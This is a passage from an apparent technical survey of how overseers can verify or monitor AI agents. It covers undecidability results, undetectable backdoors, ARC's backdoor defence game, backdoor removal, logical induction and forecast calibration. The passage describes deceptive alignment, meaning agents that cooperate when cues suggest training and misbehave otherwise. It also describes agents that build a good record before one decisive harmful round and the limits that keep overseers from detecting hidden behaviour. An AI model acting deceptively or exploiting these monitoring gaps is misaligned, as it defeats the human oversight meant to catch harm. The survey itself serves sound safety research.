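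*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* applies this reasoning to language models that run programs as tools. Even if the model always finishes choosing its next action, no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever request a dangerous program. Any method that certifies only safe agents must fail to certify some safe agent. The proof uses an agent that keeps checking whether the method has certified it. The agent requests a harmless program each time it finds that it has not been certified, and would request a dangerous one if it had been. A method that certifies only safe agents can therefore never certify this one, so the agent never requests a dangerous program and is in fact safe.

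*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next modification. A second system powerful enough to supervise the first does not solve the problem, because someone would have to verify the supervisor too.

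Real agents have limited memory and time, which makes verifying their safety decidable but still hard. If an agent's context has a fixed size and its tools always stop, it must eventually halt or return to an earlier context. An overseer could therefore determine whether it is safe by simulating it, but this may take exponentially many steps. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A verifier that can only query the agent may have to try every possible context. A context with ten entries of 1,000 possible values each could require about 10³⁰ queries.

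These theorems all concern procedures that must give the right answer for every program in a large class. They do not identify a particular agent that nobody can verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys similar hardness results for neural networks and notes that they describe the worst case, so particular systems and properties may still be easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle.

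An overseer can therefore refuse any agent it cannot verify. Many compilers work this way. Their type checkers reject some programs that would have run without error, and programmers rewrite those programs in a form that the checker accepts. By the certification theorem, such an overseer will always turn away some safe agents. This is acceptable if the remaining ones are useful enough, but whether they would be is the main point of disagreement. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can hold a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. An overseer could instead require a new check before each modification takes effect, but the agent would have to wait for the result and forgo any changes that the checker could not verify.

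### Two cryptographic limits on detection

Cryptographic results limit what testing can detect, even for finite models and efficient overseers. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can in some cases hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient examiner can distinguish it from an honest model (recounted in Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves, also under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from benign ones, and that in one natural setting filtering the outputs is also intractable.

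The result on hidden behaviour concerns an examiner who must judge a whole model in advance. The overseer's task may be easier if it only has to decide whether the current input triggers the hidden behaviour.

### A game of attack and defence

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study that easier task. A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on certain inputs, known as triggers, and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. The researchers, from ARC, define a game for a class of functions that map n-bit inputs to 0 or 1:

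1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class that differs from f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f* and x*. It must say which.

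The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw further inputs from D. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger is drawn after the attacker chooses f so that the attacker cannot tailor f to it. In the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. The backdoor would then remove an unusual output at x* instead of adding one. Whether the defender received f or f*, the function would almost certainly output 0 on the input in question, so the defender could only guess.

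For a defender with unlimited computation, the answer depends on the VC dimension d of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence works when the attacker may change much less than a fraction 1/d of the inputs. If it may change about that much, it can take d inputs on which every pattern is possible, make them equally likely and change only the value at the trigger. The values on the other inputs then give no clue about what the value there should be.

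The winning strategy predicts what the function should output on the suspect input. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it received and applies a learning algorithm to make the prediction. With probability at least 4/5, the sample contains none of the altered inputs, and the prediction then depends only on values of the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual output. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, the proof gives an error probability of about 0.15%.

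The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, which almost always finds a good approximation from random examples, the same strategy becomes efficient, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable when ε is small enough. The converse fails, at least when programs may consult a shared table of random values. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the functions are too random to learn, but each function's description lists its one exceptional input, so the defender only needs to read it.

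No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers every efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient test can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Much remains unknown about the classes between the learnable ones and the class of all circuits. Christiano and colleagues ask about circuits of logarithmic depth, which are not efficiently learnable if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

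### A defence that looks at how the answer arose

Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branches on its value and ends at a leaf labelled 0 or 1. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to follow the tree to the leaf for the suspect input and raise an alarm if that leaf is unusually deep.

In a tree that never checks the same bit twice, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the altered one. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along both paths gets the same answer as the trigger from each tree, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of inputs. Since the attacker may change the answers on at most a fraction ε of inputs, k + k* must be at least log₂(1/ε).

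If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, at least one of the two leaves has depth 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, which is less than one in a million. The attacker chose the original tree before seeing the trigger, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the altered tree. An alarm that sounds at depth 30 or more therefore misses a backdoor less than once in a million games, and false alarms on untouched trees are equally rare.

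Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its answer and does not run the function on any other input. A cruder version can fail. Given a Boolean formula, which combines its inputs through AND and OR gates, a defender might look for gates that receive unusual combinations of values. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a very simple one on a single input, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination with probability at least 1/8. No single gate therefore looks unusual when the trigger arrives, and the defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the rare condition.

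ARC studies backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an agent learns to cooperate when cues suggest that it is in training and to misbehave when those cues are absent. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f a fully cooperative agent and x* an input on which the deceptive agent misbehaves. Christiano and colleagues note that, unlike in the game, no rule makes a deceptive agent's trigger random. A defence based on learning is also doubtful, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They expect mechanistic defences to work better against deceptive alignment but have few examples of them. However, an overseer who trained the agent has the training data and the whole training history, which the defender in the game lacks.

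### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues explain how an overseer could remove a backdoor that it cannot detect. They compare this to washing your hands without first looking for germs, a comparison they credit to Or Zamir. Their method builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, a user can pick a random number, such as 62, and ask P for 7 + 62 and 5 − 62. The correct answers are 69 and 43, and the user then asks P to add them, which should give 12. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs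 P gets wrong.

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses which inputs the model gets wrong. The overseer therefore queries the model on random inputs, where it is usually right, and works out the answer to the original question from the outputs. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against manipulated inputs, fails here because it queries the model at points close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

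In the setting Goldwasser and colleagues study, the overseer receives a suspect model whose average error is at most ε₀ and produces a clean one. They define success as a clean model that is accurate on average and follows essentially the same distribution whichever suspect model the attacker supplied. That distribution must be one the overseer would have trusted from the start. The clean model can still be wrong on a particular input, but the attacker cannot have arranged the error.

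The overseer does not need to trust the suspect model. It can check the model's average error with about 1/ε₀² correctly labelled random examples. Security depends on the assumption that the task's true answers have a certain known structure and that the attacker does not control those answers.

One version produces a whole new model. The inputs are uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s, and the true answers are close to a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a subset of the input bits. Each nonzero weight must be at least τ in absolute value. The overseer queries the suspect model to learn which parities matter, discards the model, and estimates the weights of those parities from fresh, correctly labelled examples.

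This works because any accurate model must give large weights to the same parities. If the suspect model and the ideal sum each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², their weights on any parity differ by at most τ/3. In the suspect model, the parities that matter therefore have weights of at least 2τ/3, and the rest have at most τ/3. A search for weights above τ/2 returns the same list whatever else the attacker has done, and that list is the only information taken from the suspect model.

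An untrusted model can save the overseer computation. The method covers decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of input bits, and it runs in polynomial time if the suspect model is accurate enough. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples alone.

A less demanding version cleans one answer at a time. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of n numbers and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region. To answer a question x*, the overseer picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, queries the suspect model at both, and extrapolates linearly from those two values to x*. The points depend on each other, but each on its own is uniformly distributed, so the model is probably accurate at both. The overseer repeats this and takes the median of the results. The number of queries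 does not grow with n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

This method loses precision. Random points in high dimensions tend to be far from x*, so small errors grow by a factor of about n as the line is extended. The attacker can still choose exactly where the answer falls within the resulting margin of error. If the noise in the true answers is benign, the overseer can use some trusted examples to estimate and remove the bias, which also reduces the growth in error.

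For polynomials of degree d, the overseer queries d + 1 points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ. Some such growth is unavoidable if the answer must be close to the true polynomial. Two polynomials can nearly coincide on almost all of a high-dimensional ball and still differ by 1 at its centre, so an overseer using a model that is accurate almost everywhere may not be able to tell which polynomial is correct at the centre.

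The two 2024 papers give the attacker different powers. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the task but not the trigger, and the defender can read the model's code. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the task, and their overseer only queries the model. Their version is closer to the situation of an overseer who fears one carefully chosen disaster, provided the overseer knows enough about the task's structure.

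That condition is hard to meet. If the correct answers have no structure, knowing the answer for one input doesn't help the overseer infer the answer for another, and querying the suspect model is no more useful than seeing random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that cleaning a model is then no easier than learning the task again. They describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether common real-world tasks have suitable structure and whether access to a model's internals would help.

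The overseer also lacks the labelled examples needed to check a suspect model's accuracy on tasks that only a stronger agent can perform. Self-correction can still help if the structure of the task is known and somebody can verify answers to typical questions. The overseer can then derive an answer it can trust to an unusual question from the agent's answers to typical ones.

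## Probabilities for computations the overseer cannot finish

An overseer that has an agent's program and its next input, but not the time to run the program, can still bet sensibly on the output. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) illustrates this with a car whose licence plate reads 7614829. A friend with no special talent for arithmetic claims that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. About 6% of numbers near that size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance that it is prime by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 22%. A one-dollar bet on "prime" then gains $1.42 on average. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but someone who took the same bet on many such plates would come out well ahead.

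The digits on the plate already determine the answer, so ordinary probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this problem back to at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good discussed it. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined full consistency for probabilities over logical sentences, which only a reasoner with unlimited time can achieve. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern studied uncertainty under limited resources in the 1980s, and Halpern and Rafael Pass later modelled decision-makers whose utility falls as they use more computation. Some proposals applied the rules of probability only after someone had proved the relevant implication. That left open what probabilities to assign before the proof, the question logical induction addresses.

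### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each logical sentence as an asset that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner prices the asset for "this program outputs 1 on input 7" at 30 cents, it gives that claim a probability of 30%. The reasoner sets new prices every day and must buy or sell at those prices.

A slow deductive process releases theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of elementary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. If a program stops on some input, a record of the run amounts to a proof of its output, so the process will eventually release a theorem stating that output. This may take an enormous number of days for a long computation, and the reasoner needs sensible probabilities for the possible outputs in the meantime.

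A trader is a program that tries to profit from bad prices. On day n, it outputs a strategy in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a rule that turns the prices through day n into buy and sell orders. The rule must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can change an order only slightly.

Many of the trader's shares will concern claims that nobody has settled. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares on day n by considering every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems released so far and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader a possible net worth. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worths, over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that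 meets this criterion.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on and never risks more than a fixed sum. The criterion therefore rules out a price that stays at 50 cents forever.

A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose the deductive process has shown that a program outputs either 0 or 1 on some input, but not which, and shares in the two claims cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth $10 whichever output is correct. If such bargains kept appearing, the prices would be exploitable, so the prices of mutually exclusive outputs that cover all the possibilities must eventually add up to about $1, even while the computation is too long to finish.

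The criterion also requires prices to become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, the claim "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, however long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth claim on day n must approach 1 as n grows. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might verify enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones before he could check them.

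### How the algorithm finds its prices

It is not obvious that such prices exist, because the orders depend on the prices, and the prices have to be set with the orders already taken into account. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. This difficulty disappears if each trader's orders change continuously with the price, because a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

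For example, suppose two traders trade shares in a single sentence. At price p, the first orders 0.3 − p shares, so it buys below 30 cents and sells above, and the second orders 0.7 − p shares. If the market gives the first trader's orders twice the weight of the second's, the total order is 2(0.3 − p) + (0.7 − p), which is zero at p ≈ 0.43. At that price, the combined order cannot win anything.

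With many sentences, the algorithm relies on a map that raises the price of every sentence the combined traders want to buy and lowers the price of every sentence they want to sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders either place no order for a sentence, buy it at $1 or sell it at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm searches through fractional prices until it finds a set close enough to an unchanged one that the combined traders can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Their total gain over all days is then at most $1.

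The last step is to combine infinitely many traders. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and makes a copy of trader k for every whole-dollar budget b. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than b, and gives that copy the weight 2^−(k + b), so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would too, and that copy's weighted winnings would eventually exceed $3. The combined gain would then exceed its $1 limit even if the other copies lost $2. This is impossible, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

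### A program that outputs 1 on 30% of inputs

Suppose the agent's program stops on every input and outputs 1 on 30% of them, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict. The overseer wants to assign a probability on day n to the claim φₙ, "the program outputs 1 on input n", long before anyone can finish the run.

If the price is 25 cents on infinitely many days, a trader can buy on those days. A thousand shares cost $250 and pay about $300, for a profit of about $50. The trader earns this profit only if about 30% of the shares it buys pay out, which is a stronger condition than 30% of all claims being true. If the market set low prices just when the output was 0, the trader would lose money. Unpredictability must rule this out, so it must cover rules that choose inputs based on the market's prices.

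The trader must also limit its losses. If it bought a share on every cheap day while the runs took longer and longer, its unsettled shares would pile up, and there might always be a labelling under which all of them were worthless. It therefore holds at most one unsettled share in total, possibly made up of fractions, and buys more only as earlier claims are settled. To stay efficient, it gives its check for settled claims only n steps on day n. It may learn of a result late, but it always learns of it eventually. Suppose the price keeps falling more than ε below 0.3. After enough trades, the trader's net worth is at least

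−1 + (ε/4) × (number of shares bought),

and the number of shares bought grows without limit. This would exploit the market. If the price kept rising more than ε above 0.3, a trader that sold instead of buying would exploit it in the same way. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach 0.3. Once the run on input n is complete, the price of φₙ moves to 0 or 1.

The general theorem needs a definition of unpredictability. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 otherwise. A weighting gives each claim a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with infinite total weight, and an efficient rule may compute the weights as a continuous function of the prices so far. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

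(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n grows.

Suppose the claims are pseudorandom with frequency p, an efficient program can write them down in order, and the underlying theory is consistent and eventually proves or refutes each one. Then, by the theorem, the price of φₙ on day n tends to p. The overseer doesn't need to know p in advance, but it must assume the claims are pseudorandom, since nobody can check every efficient weighting.

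The condition about writing down the claims can fail if a stronger agent chooses which inputs to ask about, because the agent may use computations that no efficient program can reproduce. It could then ask only about inputs on which its program outputs 1, and the theorem would not apply.

If an efficient rule can partly predict the pattern, the prices must reflect that. Suppose the program outputs 1 on half of the even inputs and a tenth of the odd ones, and is otherwise unpredictable. The overall frequency is still 30%, but if every price stayed at 0.3, a trader could profit by buying only on even inputs. The prices must therefore approach 0.5 on even inputs and 0.1 on odd ones.

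Unpredictable outputs may also come in long runs. Garrabrant and colleagues consider blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more claims, where one hard-to-predict digit of π decides whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false. A reasoner is right to assign 50% to each claim, yet its record looks terrible after a billion true claims in a row. The frequency of true claims never settles, so the theorem above does not cover this case. A stronger version, which uses only selections sparse enough for earlier answers to arrive before many new claims come up, still gives a probability of 0.5. An agent whose errors come in such runs can make a sound forecaster look badly calibrated for a long time.

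*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, includes a similar use. It discusses programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will cooperate. Such a program either finds a proof within its budget or does not. Levine suggests logical induction as one way for it to hold a degree of confidence about the other program while it is still searching.

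### What these prices leave open

The theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, but an overseer has to act on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every provable claim and every ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε. Such a function would let us decide whether any given claim is provable, which no algorithm can do in general. We could search for a proof and, at the same time, search for some ε and a day past its deadline on which the price was 1 − ε or lower. The first search would succeed if the claim were provable. Otherwise the second would, because the price of an unprovable claim settles below 1. This rules out a single deadline formula for all provable claims, but not for a narrower class.

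The criterion also doesn't guarantee accurate prices on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to 0, because exploitation requires unlimited profits and a finite number of bad days offers only finite ones. The theorems therefore don't rule out a badly wrong price for a single decision, even if that decision matters more than all the agent's others.

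Rare failures are a related problem. If an agent fails unpredictably on one input in a million, the theorem implies that the probability assigned to failure eventually approaches one in a million. Until it gets very close, however, it could be one in ten thousand, or zero. Both are within a hundredth of a percentage point of the right answer, but an overseer who multiplies the probability by the harm from a disaster would reach very different conclusions.

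Checking individual inputs does not make the overseer certain about all of them. Suppose an agent never produces a forbidden output, but the theory cannot prove that it never will. The probability assigned on day n to "no forbidden output on input n" approaches 1 as n grows, but the probability of "no forbidden output on any input" settles below 1, however many inputs the overseer verifies. Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should become certain of a general claim as it sees every instance confirmed. No computable method can do this and also become fully consistent in the limit.

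Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say that it uses its resources inefficiently. To test one candidate set of prices, it checks the traders' gains under every labelling of the sentences they trade as true or false, which for 100 sentences could mean 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. It also cannot focus on a claim the overseer cares about, and it guarantees nothing about questions such as what would have followed if a deterministic agent had acted differently. The researchers suggest that a version with simple traders and a limited subject might work in practice, but they had not tested one.

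A price also comes without reasons. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". An overseer can see that a price has fallen but not which feature of the agent's program made it fall. With a heuristic argument, the overseer could at least see the grounds for the estimate.

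Logical induction provides a coherent standard for a computable reasoner, which can hold probabilities about unfinished computations without falling into contradiction. A single requirement, resistance to efficient traders, implies many properties that researchers had proposed separately, including a form of trust in the reasoner's own later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the role of logical induction to that of Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction that has influenced practical methods.

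### The best efficient estimate

Kosoy starts from a family of questions instead of a growing list of theorems. The inputs x come from a known probability distribution for each problem size k, and f(x) is the correct answer, for example 1 if the agent's program outputs 1 on x and 0 otherwise. An estimator P is an efficient algorithm that outputs a number for each x. It is optimal if, for every other efficient estimator Q,

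E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε,

where ε becomes negligible as k grows. Squared error is a natural measure because a forecaster minimises it, on average, by reporting its true probability.

In the example with 30% of outputs equal to 1, the constant estimate 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If no efficient algorithm can predict the pattern, none can achieve a lower error. If instead the program outputs 1 on half of the even inputs and a tenth of the odd ones, estimating 0.5 for even inputs and 0.1 for odd ones lowers the error to 0.17.

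A stricter definition refers to tests of the errors. It requires that for every efficient test S, which assigns a number to each input,

|E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x)]| ≤ ε.

Let the test S be 1 on even inputs and 0 on odd ones. The constant estimate 0.3 is on average 0.2 too low on even inputs, which make up half the total, so the expectation of S times (estimate − outcome) is −0.1, which reveals a bias. Raising the estimate by 0.2 on even inputs removes this bias and cuts the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.19. A test for odd inputs detects the remaining bias, and correcting it cuts the error to 0.17.

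The same step works for any test. Let c be the expectation above for a test S. Subtracting a multiple t of S from the estimate changes the squared error by −2tc + t²E[S²], and the best choice of t lowers it by c²/E[S²]. If P's error is within ε of the best possible, then |c| is at most √ε for every test with values between −1 and 1. Conversely, suppose P passes every efficient test. For any rival Q, the difference P − Q is an efficient test, and since P passes it, Q cannot do noticeably better. Kosoy proves versions of both statements for algorithms that may use short advice that depends only on the problem size, such as the best value of t.

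Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. The estimates for two mutually exclusive properties add up, conditional estimates follow the usual ratio rule, and estimates multiply for properties that are independent in a suitable sense. They are calibrated, up to an error that grows as the group of inputs with similar estimates gets rarer. If tests can have a bias of up to 10⁻⁴ and a group contains one input in a million, the guarantee allows the property to hold with any frequency in that group. Outcome indistinguishability is a similar requirement for forecasts of events in the world.

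If one-way functions exist, some questions have fully determined answers, but the best efficient estimate is always 1/2. For example, the overseer might be given f(x), where f is a one-to-one one-way function, and asked for a bit computed from x that no efficient algorithm can guess better than a coin flip. With the computing power it has, the overseer cannot do better than saying 50% every time, even if an agent that knows x can always answer correctly.

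Kosoy's existence theorems show that every problem of this type has a good estimator, given a little advice for each problem size and a suitable definition of small error. The proof is simple because the advice can be the best short program for that size, but the proof does not give the overseer a way to find that program.

The second theorem gives a procedure for problems where one can efficiently produce random inputs together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The overseer generates many such examples, runs every sufficiently short program on them and keeps the program with the smallest squared error. For example, the input might be the product of two large random primes, and the question whether the smaller prime ends in 7. The overseer cannot factor the product of two unknown primes, but it can choose the primes first, multiply them and record the answer. It can therefore make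 as many solved examples as its computing power allows. No comparable method is known for the outputs of an arbitrary long computation. If the overseer can only create an example by running the agent's program, it still faces a computation it cannot finish.

When such a procedure works, it can offer more on a given day than logical induction, since the overseer can measure the chosen program's error on fresh examples. The overseer still cannot easily show that no efficient estimator does better, because that would require proving that the problem is hard. Kosoy is also more selective about questions. There is a known limit on how long it takes to settle whether the number on a licence plate is prime, but nobody can say in advance when a bet that no odd perfect number exists would pay out. Even for the plate, the estimate's relevance depends on the distribution behind it. If the friend had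 searched for a composite number with no small factors, 22% would be far too high.

### Judging hypotheses by the rewards they promise

An overseer often needs to make a decision more than it needs a probability. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers a learner that faces a sequence of choices. In each round, the learner picks an option, estimates that option's reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then sees the actual reward. It never learns the reward it would have received from the other options. Here the overseer is the learner, and one of its options might be to accept an agent's proposal.

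The overseer considers a list of hypotheses, each an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. It must meet two requirements:

- Its own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the overseer's estimate infinitely often, the overseer must have tested it by following its recommendations, and those tests must count against it. The sum of (reward − promise) over the tests must fall towards minus infinity along the rounds in which the overseer rejects the hypothesis.

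Together, the two requirements force the overseer to choose well. Suppose that in round t the overseer can take a sure payment xₜ or a bet that pays 1 if the agent's program outputs 1 on the next input. The program does so 30% of the time, unpredictably. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. The payment always matches the promise, so the overseer may reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the overseer's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.3. Tests of it yield 0.3 on average, so the overseer's estimates must also reach 0.3 in the limit. Since the estimates may not exceed the rewards on average, the overseer must earn the larger of xₜ and 0.3. It can only do this by betting when xₜ is below 0.3 and taking the payment when xₜ is above 0.3, in all but a vanishing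 fraction of rounds.

An auction meets both requirements. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The highest bidder pays its bid, the overseer follows the winner's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate, and the reward goes into the winner's account. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so one that has bad luck early on can bid again.

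The allowance limits overestimation at any finite time, because hypotheses cannot overpay by more than they have received. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis. Over a million rounds this adds up to about 24, so the overseer's estimates exceed its rewards by at most 0.000024 per round on average. But a good hypothesis low on the list may need a long time to save enough to outbid its rivals. The tenth would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to outbid a reliable rival that promises 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets the conditions and cuts this wait to about 660 rounds, but it raises the limit on average overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.0033. No such change makes it practical to list all programs in order of length, because about 2¹⁰⁰ shorter programs come before those of 100 bits.

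The auction needs only slightly more time per round than the hypotheses it covers, whereas the known algorithm for logical induction relies on brute-force search. The extra time is unavoidable as long as the overseer keeps facing real choices with estimates below 1. Without it, some hypothesis could compute the overseer's choice and recommend a different option with a higher estimate, and the overseer would never test that hypothesis.

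The theory also handles cases where an agent predicts the overseer. Suppose one option yields a reward of 0.5, and the other yields 1 if the overseer's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. If a logically omniscient overseer knew which option it would take, it would see that the other yields more and switch. An overseer that meets the two requirements comes to take the first option almost every time, because the hypothesis that recommends it always predicts its reward correctly. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, maximising expected reward with a logical inductor's probabilities doesn't work reliably here, because it requires beliefs about actions the overseer will not take.

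The overseer gives up some of what logical induction provides. It learns estimates for the options it faces, but its beliefs about related claims need not fit together. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could require this. They also say that no theory can show an overseer how to make the best use of ten hours of computing on any given problem. An overseer that meets their criterion can start with poor bets as long as it learns, and it aims only for the current round's reward.

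The overseer's hypotheses cannot include a method that takes more computation than the overseer can perform. But "accept the agent's advice and promise a reward of 0.9" takes little computation if the advice arrives with the decision problem, so the overseer can judge the advice by its results without repeating the agent's reasoning. The overseer has to follow the advice to test it, and must do so repeatedly if the hypothesis keeps promising more than the overseer's estimate. That is reasonable when each mistake does little harm. However, the criterion counts a disaster as one round with a reward of 0, and an agent that gave good advice until one decisive round would have an excellent record when that round came.

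## Checking the forecasts of a stronger predictor

An agent might report that a plan has a 1% chance of causing harm. If the overseer approves the plan and nothing goes wrong, that fits the forecast, but it would also be likely if the true chance were 0.1% or 10%. Even if the plan does cause harm, the forecast may have been right. An overseer can therefore check such forecasts only by comparing many of them with their outcomes.

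Let x be the description of a case, such as a plan, drawn from some distribution. The outcome y is 1 if harm follows and 0 if not, and p(x) is the agent's forecast of the probability of harm. The true probability p*(x) is the chance of harm given everything in the description. If the description always determines the outcome, p*(x) is 0 or 1 in every case. The overseer sees outcomes but never p*(x).

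A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value v that it uses,

E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

If the forecasts are calibrated, one in a hundred of the plans with a 1% forecast will cause harm. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows why this helps someone who has to act. Its example is whether to carry an umbrella, but the reasoning also applies to approving plans. Suppose approving a harmful plan incurs a loss of 99 and rejecting a harmless one incurs a loss of 1. At a forecast of v, the average loss is 99v for approval and 1 − v for rejection, so the overseer should reject plans with forecasts of 1% or above. Calibration guarantees that these are the real average losses, so no other rule based only on the forecasts does better, even if the forecasts are far from p*.

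Even an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated, as in the chess example. It only has to give every plan the overall rate of harm. Errors on different kinds of plans can also cancel out. If 2% of plans that alter a database cause harm, and an equal number of other plans never do, a forecast of 1% for every plan is calibrated, even though it is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

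Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced two stronger conditions in 2018, in research on fairness. Both use a collection of groups of cases, which may overlap, and a tolerance α:

- Multiaccuracy requires the average forecast in every group S to be within α of the actual rate: |E[y | S] − E[p(x) | S]| ≤ α.
- Multicalibration requires calibration within every group: |E[y | S and p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α for every group S and every value v, except values that are too rare in the group to estimate.

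If every plan has a 50% chance of causing harm, a forecaster could assign a harm probability of 0 to a random half of the plans and 1 to the rest. Its average forecast would be right in every simple group, so it would be multiaccurate. But half of the plans it assigned 0 would cause harm, so it would not be calibrated.

### Real and simulated outcomes

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, treat a forecaster as a model that can generate outcomes. For each case x, the forecaster's simulated outcome ỹ is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. The forecaster is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test A in the class satisfies

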